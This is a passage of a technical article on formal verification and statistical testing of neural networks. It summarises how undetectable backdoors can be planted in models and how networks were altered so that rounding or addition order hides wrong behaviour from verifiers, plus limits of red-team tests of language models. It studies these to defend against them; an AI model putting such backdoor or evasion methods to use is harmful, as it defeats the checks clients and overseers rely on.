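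The volume of a set of inputs also differs from the probability that an input will fall in it. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the share of a region's inputs that violate a property, and notes that it can be read as a probability. That reading is correct when every input in the region is equally likely. The worked network is right on half of [0, 1], but it is always right if the inputs that occur in practice all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and always wrong if they all lie above 0.8.

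When the inputs are a few physical measurements, an engineer may be able to use the unproved volume to bound the probability of error. Suppose no state in the VCAS region is more than twice as likely as it would be under uniform sampling. PREMAP left at most 9.2% of the volume unproved, so the chance of wrong advice would be at most 18.4%.

For images, no such factor is useful, because photographs occupy almost none of the space of possible pixel values. A classifier could give acceptable outputs on all but a tiny fraction of that space and still misclassify every photograph. If the proportion is below 100%, an attacker can also look for inputs in the remaining part.

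### How a logic puzzle becomes a network

Better engineering can make PREMAP faster, but there is a theoretical obstacle to a method that is always both exact and fast. Katz and colleagues turned 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a network, and so proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also give a quick way to solve every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

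The translation works like this:

1. Each variable becomes an input that should be 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. Each clause becomes a ReLU. For "a or b or not c", let s = a + b + (1 − c). The clause's value is 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 0 if all three terms are false and exactly 1 if one, two or three are true.
3. The network adds up the clause values. With n clauses, the total is n only if every clause is true.
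4. Further ReLUs rule out inputs between 0 and 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds on [0, 1] only at the two ends.

The function in the last step is the network from the worked example, since ReLU(2x − 1) equals 2·ReLU(x − 0.5). Its output is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between them.

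The forbidden output is then a total of n with all these conditions satisfied. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The network needs one ReLU for each clause and at most two for each variable, so it is not much bigger than the formula. A verifier that always answered such queries quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

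That argument shows the problem is at least as hard as anything in NP. The problem is also in NP, because running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly confirms it or rules it out.

The complementary problem is proving that no counterexample exists. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness questions about ReLU networks, including a global one, are co-NP-complete. No single input can prove that such a property holds, and unless NP and co-NP are equal, some true robustness properties have no short proof.

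*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that the question would reduce to linear programming if the activation functions had no bends. Computers solve linear programs efficiently.

The problem can still be hard when a network has only a few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole 3-SAT assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, or about 0.453. A narrow network reads the digits and outputs zero exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether some number of this form gives zero is again NP-complete. Splitting the input range works well on the ACAS Xu networks, but it won't necessarily work well on every network with few inputs.

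### Counting the failures

An exact preimage would also give the exact number of failures, and counting failures is probably harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues' exact method uses an ordinary complete verifier to check whether a region contains any input that violates the property and any input that satisfies it. If the region contains both, the method halves it and checks each half the same way, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

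On the worked network, two rounds of halving are enough to separate the acceptable inputs from the unacceptable ones. The inner two quarters of [0, 1] are acceptable, and the outer two are not, except at the points where they meet the inner quarters. Marzari and colleagues used a small example of their own, with two input values rounded to two decimal places, and found that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible combinations (87.7%) violated the property.

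They proved that the counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that ask how many solutions there are, whereas NP problems ask whether there is one. The counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't always #P-complete, but this one is, because the 3-SAT translation matches each solution of the formula to exactly one violating input. Counting violations therefore also counts solutions, a problem already known to be #P-complete.

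Because the exact method soon becomes too slow, Marzari and colleagues also propose a randomised one, which they tested on ACAS Xu. It samples violations, cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats these steps until the region is small enough to count exactly, then scales the result up. This gives a lower limit on the violation rate that holds with a known probability. A guarantee needs an upper limit on failures, which the method can provide by counting acceptable inputs instead.

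### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness means that no known method is fast on every network. The networks in the proof are built from logic formulas rather than trained, so the proof doesn't show that the networks people want to verify are among the slow cases.

Tools can sometimes verify even networks built this way, at moderate sizes. Edoardo Manino translated 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks for a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe. Each formula had 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Trying every assignment of 100 variables would take about 10^30 runs, yet four tools solved all 100 queries, with an average time limit of 100 seconds. These formulas are small for dedicated 3-SAT programs, so the result is only mild evidence that 2^n overstates the computation usually needed.

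The difficulty also depends on how someone writes the network down. ReluSplitter, a program behind another benchmark, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. On [0, 1], for example, x is equal to

0.5 + ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x),

which replaces one ReLU that is always active with two that are undecided. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 queries in that benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT solved 94. Somebody who wants a proof can go in the other direction and train a network to have few undecided ReLUs.

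So the hardness results rule out a verifier that is exact and fast on every network, unless P = NP. A verifier could still work well on networks that people design or train to be easy to verify.

### Proofs over every state of a controller

Verifiers already cover the whole domain for some small controllers, as they did for the safety certificates in the cersyve benchmark. Each query in that benchmark uses a single network that combines the certificate, the controller and a model of how the system moves.

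The worked network shows why such a proof covers all future time. Let x be the water level in a tank, between 0 and 1, and let y(x) be the level one minute later. The tank is safe below 0.6, and a certificate marks the levels from 0 to 0.5 as safe. The linear bounds proved y ≤ 0.5 for every x in [0, 1], and y is never negative. A level that starts in the marked set is therefore still in it a minute later and, by the same argument, every minute after that.

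The benchmark includes two versions of each certificate, one from an initial training stage and one that its designers trained further. The results split evenly between proofs and refutations, as one would expect if the further training repaired all the certificates, but the published totals don't show which versions passed.

### Global robustness and abstention

Global robustness also concerns a whole domain, but it compares pairs of inputs. A verifier can check it by analysing two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of ReLUs and can square the number of cases. Limiting how fast the output can change anywhere takes less computation. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input. It is 1 in the worked network, because the output always rises or falls at the same rate as x, so two inputs within ε of each other have outputs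 within ε.

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built classifiers that use such a limit to certify their own robustness. These "GloRo nets" have one extra output, which means "abstain". For each input, the network uses an upper bound on how fast the scores can change to check whether another class could outscore the top class within a distance ε. If one could, the network abstains. Otherwise, every input within ε has the same top class. The network therefore satisfies the form of global robustness that allows abstention.

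The bound is the product of a limit for each layer. It is the same for every input, so the check at run time takes almost no computation. But the bound can be far too large. Suppose the worked network sorts inputs into those with y ≥ 0.25 and the rest, and ε is 0.05. With the true constant, 1, the network has to abstain only when y is within 0.05 of the threshold, which happens on 20% of [0, 1]. The layer limits are √2 and √5, which give a bound of about 3.2. With that bound, the network abstains on 63% of [0, 1], mostly unnecessarily.

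Leino and colleagues reduce the waste by counting abstentions as errors during training, which favours networks with tight bounds. On CIFAR-10 they reached a certified accuracy of about 58% for changes of up to 36/255 in Euclidean distance. A change of that size could alter one colour value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 by about two thirds of a level each.

GloRo nets therefore give users a practical membership check, though only for stability.

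### Backdoors that nobody can find

The 3-SAT proof shows that hard networks exist, but not whether they occur in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to make one deliberately. In the paper's attack, someone who trains a model for a client hides a backdoor in it, a secret way to change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

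The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Almost no ordinary input contains a valid signature, so the model does as well in tests as the same model without the component. A client who can run both models on any chosen inputs still can't find an input where they differ, because finding one would mean forging a signature.

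This result assumes that secure signatures exist and that the client has a realistic amount of computing time. It also assumes that the client can run the model but not read its weights, because someone who reads them might notice the extra component.

The second construction survives even that inspection, but it applies to a narrower class of models, those using random Fourier features. In this method, the first layer's weights are random and only the later layers are trained. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret direction. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Neither construction covers large networks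 trained in the usual way.

If a perturbation ball contains an input that triggers a backdoor of this kind, the ball isn't robust, so a sound verifier will never certify it. But a fast verifier can't regularly certify comparable models without the backdoor either. If it could, a client could use it to tell them from the backdoored models, which by assumption nobody can do quickly.

The client can avoid this problem by asking for a model trained so that a verifier can prove its robustness. If the verifier proves that the model is robust within a ball around an input, no backdoor can change the class within that ball, whoever trained the network.

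## Does a proof about a network cover the product that contains it?

A robustness proof lets a client rule out a hidden backdoor near an input if the verifier analysed the same network the client runs. Usually the two differ a little, because verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, while a computer rounds almost every result. The verifier may also have bugs, and the product contains sensors, motors and ordinary code that the proof leaves out.

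### Rounding, precision and order

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant digits. It can represent 2^24 (16,777,216) but not 2^24 + 1, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. A computer working from left to right in this format therefore gets

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0.

The 64-bit format has 53 significant digits and gives the correct answer, 1. The 32-bit format also gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first.

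Each layer of a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so its output depends slightly on the precision of the arithmetic and the order of the additions. According to Szász and colleagues, the order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes together. On parallel processors, the order can change from one run to the next.

Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to x/(|x| + 1), which never falls as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but raising x by about 0.000003 lowers the result to about 0.93749994. A verifier that assumed exact arithmetic could correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, and the program would still violate that property.

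### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. Interval methods achieve theoretical soundness by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. This rounding doesn't guarantee practical soundness if the program may add numbers in a different order from the verifier.

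In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result of 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 depends on the order of addition. From left to right, the running totals are 2, 2^24 + 2 and 2. The format can represent all of them without rounding, so interval arithmetic gives the range [2, 2]. A program that starts with 2^24 loses each 1 to rounding and returns 0. This range contains the exact sum but not the program's answer.

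Szász and colleagues prove that in any standard floating-point environment that allows every order of addition, there are inputs and an order for which interval arithmetic misses a possible output. The same holds for verifiers based on CROWN or zonotopes, because they also evaluate their final formulas in a particular order. Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the program always uses one known order and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding. Otherwise the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

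To test real verifiers, researchers altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on where it ran. Each altered network contains a few extra units that react to the precision or the order of additions and switch the network to wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

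Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. All eight missed the backdoor that depended on precision. Of the three backdoors that depended on order, all eight verifiers caught the easiest, four caught the middle one, and none caught the hardest. Missing the hardest seems less serious, because it never activated in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. The researchers argue that a verifier should find it anyway, because listing every order that a complex system might use is very hard.

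A theoretically sound proof rules out a backdoor only in the network as computed in exact arithmetic. A client who wants to rule out backdoors therefore needs a proof about the program that runs the network.

### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

Szász and colleagues built their networks to deceive a verifier. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also examined networks that nobody had tampered with. The experiments used a robustness checker (a "certifier") that, much like GloRo nets, compares the margin with Lε, where L limits how fast the margin can change. Tobler and colleagues had formally verified this certifier, and it calculates with exact fractions, so a wrong certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

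For each of three image classifiers, Murray collected 30 wrong certificates, in which the certifier approved an input although the 32-bit network gave a different class to another input within the certified distance. But these distances were only about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. At the distances normally tested on these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no such case. The rounding errors were tiny compared with the margin in most certificates.

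Someone who controls the weights can change that. Murray altered the networks with changes that almost cancel out in exact arithmetic but magnify rounding errors about a million times. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. On an altered CIFAR-10 classifier, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

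Murray's remedy is to subtract an allowance for rounding, E, and approve an input only if

margin − Lε − E > 0.

E covers the rounding error at the input plus the largest possible rounding error anywhere in the perturbation ball. A larger L couldn't replace E, because Lε shrinks to zero as ε does, while rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The certifier calculates E from the weights, layer by layer. When a layer adds up n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation, plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. This limit holds whatever order the products are added in. For 784 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2^−24 and the factor is about 0.005%. In 16-bit arithmetic with 11 significant bits, u is 2^−11 and the factor is about 47%. Murray found that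 the accumulated bounds at this precision were too loose to certify anything useful. This is a drawback because specialised chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

At 32 bits, the method rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, took milliseconds per input, and lowered certified accuracy only slightly on every model except the CIFAR-10 one. Measuring how far the 32-bit network's values differ from those of a 64-bit copy recovered most of the accuracy lost on that model. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most models.

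So a practically sound method exists, at least for dense ReLU networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python certifying program is not verified.

### The program and the exported file

A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Software verifiers can already handle floating-point numbers in C programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 examples, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, for which the correct answers were known. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% and the wrong one on 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

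Most neural network verifiers read a copy of the network exported to ONNX, a common file format, rather than the code that implements it. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence and refers readers to software libraries for the details of some other operations. Two programs could therefore interpret the same file differently without either being clearly wrong. A working group in the ONNX community has begun to design a stricter version for safety-related systems.

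### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are large programs, and some of them make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list the answers that lost points in the main track of the 2026 verification contest:

| Tool | Correct answers | Answers that lost points |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
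| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both false verdicts and cases where a tool reported a counterexample but failed to supply it in valid form. The second kind of error is less dangerous because it wouldn't lead anyone to deploy a network. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Of the 94 NeuralSAT answers in this column, 86 came from safeNLP, the text benchmark, and the published totals don't show which kind they were. About 3.4% of all NeuralSAT's answers were errors, compared with 0.03% of α,β-CROWN's.

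These counts are probably too low, since a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks were designed to expose such mistakes. One contains networks that Edoardo Manino built from logic formulas, and half of the formulas have a solution. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors occurred there. The other, SoundnessBench, includes properties with counterexamples that its designers hid from ordinary attacks. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the benchmark's 60 queries correctly and lost points on the remaining one. Vibecheck answered only 53 but made no mistakes, and it came first because wrong answers carried a heavy penalty. Good scores on these benchmarks are still only test results for the verifier.

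Rounding also affects how the organisers judge counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted inputs slightly outside the stated set. If a property held throughout the set but failed just beyond its edge, one tool could prove it, another could submit a counterexample from just outside the set, and the rules could count both as correct. The stricter 2026 rule prevents this. The organisers run each submitted input through one fixed version of a program called ONNX Runtime, on a CPU. This makes the contest repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a different program or processor could lead to a different verdict in borderline cases.

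### Proofs that a second program can check

Running the network can confirm a verifier's counterexample, but a claim that none exists needs a proof. Verifying the whole verifier would be close to infeasible for a mature tool. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier records evidence for its answer and a separate proof checker examines it. The verifier Marabou can produce such proofs, and researchers have built a formally certified checker for them.

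The evidence is a tree of cases with a contradiction at the end of each branch. For the worked network y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), a proof that y never reaches 0.6 on [0, 1] could have two branches:

- If the second ReLU is inactive, y = x, and x is at most 0.5. A counterexample would need x ≥ 0.6. Adding 0.5 − x ≥ 0 to this gives 0.5 ≥ 0.6, which is false.
- If it is active, y = 1 − x, and x is at least 0.5. A counterexample would need 1 − x ≥ 0.6. Adding x ≥ 0.5 to this gives 1 ≥ 1.1, which is also false.

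The verifier may have taken a long time to find which constraints to combine and in what proportions, but the checker only has to add them up and confirm that the branches cover every case. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes doing these sums in exact fractions so that rounding can't affect the check. It also proves that a contradiction in d variables can always be shown with at most d + 1 constraints, which keeps the evidence for each branch fairly short. The number of branches is a bigger problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Proof Minimization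 in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shrink these proofs.

The contest doesn't yet require such proofs, though its organisers call requiring them a longer-term goal. Checked proofs would remove most of the doubt about verifiers but wouldn't solve the rounding problem. The certifier that Murray misled had been formally verified, and its calculations were correct for the network in exact arithmetic.

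### Controllers and the machines they control

A controller's output affects its own next input. When a cruise-control network brakes, it changes the gap it will measure a moment later. Engineers call the controlled system, here the car and its surroundings, the plant. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* distinguishes static properties, which concern one run of the network, from temporal properties, which concern how the controller and plant behave together over time.

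A static proof about a network can leave open whether the product containing it is safe. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's network always brakes when the car in front is less than 20 metres away. The car can still crash at motorway speed, because 20 metres is too short a distance to stop in.

A separate annual competition deals with temporal properties. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four participating tools in 2026 (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks carried over from the year before. The competition is meant to show what current methods can do. The organisers don't rank the tools, which differ in the systems they can model.

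#### Braking behind another car

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car travels at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly slows down. The required gap is 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the starting speed. The tool has to prove that the car keeps the required gap for five seconds. The network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, so it runs about 50 times in that period.

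The usual method computes the set of states the system can reach. A tool starts with all the permitted positions and speeds, bounds the commands the network could give, and uses the plant's equations to bound the states 0.1 seconds later. It then repeats the process from those states. Any overestimate in one step enlarges the starting set for the next.

Interval arithmetic can quickly overestimate the range of positions a system can reach. Suppose x is a position between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller adds u = −x/2 to x, which halves the distance to zero. After ten steps, x is within about 0.001 of zero. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x and [−0.5, 0.5] for u but doesn't account for u's dependence on x, so it computes [−1.5, 1.5] for the next position. After ten steps, its range is about ±58.

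The competing tools avoid much of this by tracking how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion, and splits the set of states when the result is too loose.

The proof applies to the equations that describe the physical system being controlled. For the cruise-control benchmark, these include air resistance and a delay before the car responds, but no hills or wet roads. The tool immrax can't model a command that stays fixed for 0.1 seconds, so its proof covers a slightly different system, in which the network updates its command continuously.

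A proof may also cover only a limited period. Proving that a car is safe for five seconds doesn't show that it is safe in the sixth. Safety certificates like those in the cersyve benchmark can cover all future time, but Fink and colleagues say that constructing valid ones for large networks is still a research problem. Engineers may also add a simpler backup controller that takes over in dangerous states.

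#### A pilot in the loop

VerticalCAS, another of the 12 benchmarks, is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and issues a new advisory every second. It is meant to prevent the pilot's aircraft and another from coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

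This is much closer to what passengers need than the ACAS Xu properties, which concern a single piece of advice. But the proof now depends on assumptions about how the pilot behaves. In the benchmark, a pilot advised "clear of conflict" can accelerate gently upwards, gently downwards, or do neither. If that advice continues for ten seconds, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences of choices. The benchmark also assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the pilot follows any instruction to climb or descend, so the proof does not cover a pilot who ignores one.

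#### The code between the network and the machine

Even correct equations don't cover all the software in a product. Several controllers in the competition need their output converted before it becomes a command. The surrounding program has to subtract 10 from one controller's output and multiply another's by 11. If a programmer leaves out the conversion, the machine receives the wrong command, even though every proof about the network alone remains valid.

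Cordeiro and colleagues describe a product that contains a network as a sequence of three functions. The first turns real quantities, such as speeds, into the network's inputs. The second is the network, and the third turns its outputs into actions. Safety requirements are about the real quantities, but most verifiers analyze only the network. The specification language Vehicle can pass a proved property of the network to Agda, a proof assistant, where an engineer can use it in a proof about the larger system. Cordeiro and colleagues call language support for such proofs a nascent field.

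### Who uses verification in practice

Published cases from industry are scarce. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, searched four digital libraries for studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and kept 46 of the 916 results. They list limited real-world validation among the field's main gaps. They included only published academic studies, so companies may be doing more than the review shows.

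#### Aircraft maintenance

The best-documented industrial case is probably a set of three Collins Aerospace networks that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. Airlines could use such predictions to replace parts when they wear out instead of at fixed intervals, and a future version might show pilots a component's condition during flight. The networks each have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs, mostly sensor readings taken over time.

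Seven tools in the 2026 contest settled all 62 queries about these networks. The queries are easier than the number of inputs suggests. In the robustness queries, for example, only 2 to 16 inputs vary, each by 5% to 40%. A second Collins benchmark, with 1.2 million inputs, had six queries, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

Collins proposed the first benchmark to give researchers a realistic aviation problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, the company reasoned that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance verification before the authorities will approve them, and that manufacturers will have to show that a trained model has no unintended functions. In April 2023, Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*. This shows that a manufacturer and a regulator take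 formal methods seriously, but it isn't evidence that an aircraft is flying with a verified network.

#### Cooling towers and particle beams

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for control tasks such as steering particle beams and aligning crystal collimators in the Large Hadron Collider. Fink and colleagues report that researchers there have verified some properties of a network that regulates a cooling tower.

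The researchers wanted to know whether the controller could ever run the tower's fans within a given range of speeds. A verifier looks for counterexamples, so they used it to try to prove the opposite, that the fan speed is always outside the range. Any counterexample would be an input for which the fans run within the range. This check can show whether training has left the controller unable to use part of its equipment, but not whether the controller chooses the right speed at the right time.

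Fink and colleagues found that agreeing on what to prove was itself difficult. A safety engineer might require that the temperature never exceed 60°C. A control engineer then has to turn this into conditions on the system's state, and a formal methods specialist has to write those conditions in a form a tool accepts. The three use different vocabularies and often have to repeat the process before the formal property matches the original requirement. Fink and colleagues would like a tool that safety and control engineers could use directly.

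### Standards and the law

Older safety standards don't say how to approve a neural network. IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in the process industry, doesn't consider their use, according to Fink and colleagues. They name three newer documents that do address machine learning:

- ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles
- ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, whose second part is about formal methods
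- ISO/IEC 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety

All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems but do not require them. A manufacturer that follows the recommendation still has to choose which properties to prove. A proof of local robustness around a hundred photographs and a proof that a controller stays within its limits are both formal verification, but they support very different safety claims.

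Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples. The article doesn't mention formal verification or require a proof, so a provider can try to show compliance with test results alone.

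## Can testing and statistics supply the missing guarantee?

If engineers draw test inputs at random from the source that will supply the model's inputs in use, they can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often the model fails on inputs from that source. The sign classifier in the first section misread 12 of 10,000 photographs. If those photographs were a random sample of what the car's camera sees, an engineer can be 95% confident that the classifier misreads at most about 0.19% of such images.

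A statistical limit on the model's error rate is weaker than the guarantee Goodfellow and Papernot wanted. It doesn't show that the model handles any particular new input correctly, so it adds nothing to G, the set of certified inputs.

### The rule of three

The limit is easiest to derive when no test fails. Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and each test is an independent draw. The chance that all n tests pass is

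(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If a model has a small failure rate p, the chance that n independent tests are all clean is about e^(-np), which equals 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would be clean. After n clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that observing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

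Ten thousand clean tests give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. For a service that handles a million requests a day, up to 300 daily failures are compatible with that evidence. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million clean tests.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. By this rule, a model that refuses them all has a failure rate of at most 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that gave a harmful answer once in a thousand requests would still have a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

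Even those figures assume that the 520 results are independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction divides the number of tests by 3.4, so the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

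What a test can estimate also depends on what the tester counts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts from Claude 2, an early language model, and the model card reported unusually harmful responses to 4 of the prompts. This is enough to estimate the share of prompts that can produce such a response (between 0.33% and 3.09%), but not the share of responses that are this harmful, which is what users experience.

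A deliberate search for failures can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 prompts without a model failure to favor a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% as strongly. But someone has to measure the 90% by testing the team on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a figure.

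### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft and nuclear plants need much lower failure rates than a chatbot. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10^−9. Such a system runs for about 10^10 hours on average before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

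Running the tests faster than real time is of limited help. A flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so it can fail on at most about 2.8 × 10^−15 of them. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 10^15 clean tests, or 34 years at a million tests a second. A large computing cluster could run a very small network that many times, but the inputs would have to come from a simulator, and something would have to check every answer. The resulting limit on the failure rate would apply only to the situations the simulator produces.

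Engineers sometimes try to reach such rates by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Although testing can expose dependence at ordinary failure rates, it cannot establish independence at very low ones, because if joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

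Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". These limits apply to other software too, but a trained network has no readable design that an engineer could inspect to make up for the missing tests.

### Bounds from learning theory

The rule of three requires test data that was not used in training. Statistical learning theory can also bound a model's error using the training data, and Goodfellow and Papernot describe it as the verification counterpart of measuring error on a test set. Training selects a model that does well on those examples, so the bound has to hold for every model that training could have produced.

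In a simple version, H is the number of possible models and n the number of training examples. With 95% confidence, every one of those models satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln 20)/2n).

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, the square root is about 15. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is below 1,500%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Other bounds replace ln H with smaller measures of complexity, but Goodfellow and Papernot noted that such guarantees were often too conservative for engineers to use.

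### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. The model returns a set of possible answers, and the method guarantees how often that set contains the right one. It works with any classifier that gives each class a probability. For a rate of 90%, the steps are:

1. Collect labelled examples that played no part in training, for instance 99 photographs of road signs.
2. Score each photograph as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.
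3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. For n examples and a permitted error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, return every class whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier rates a photograph as 60% "stop" and 35% "yield", the set contains both classes.

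If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true class. This holds even for a poor classifier, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over inputs. Suppose nine in ten photographs of signs are taken by day, and the sets are right for 95% of the daytime photographs but only 45% of the nighttime ones. The overall rate is still 90%, but a driver at night gets a wrong set more than half the time.

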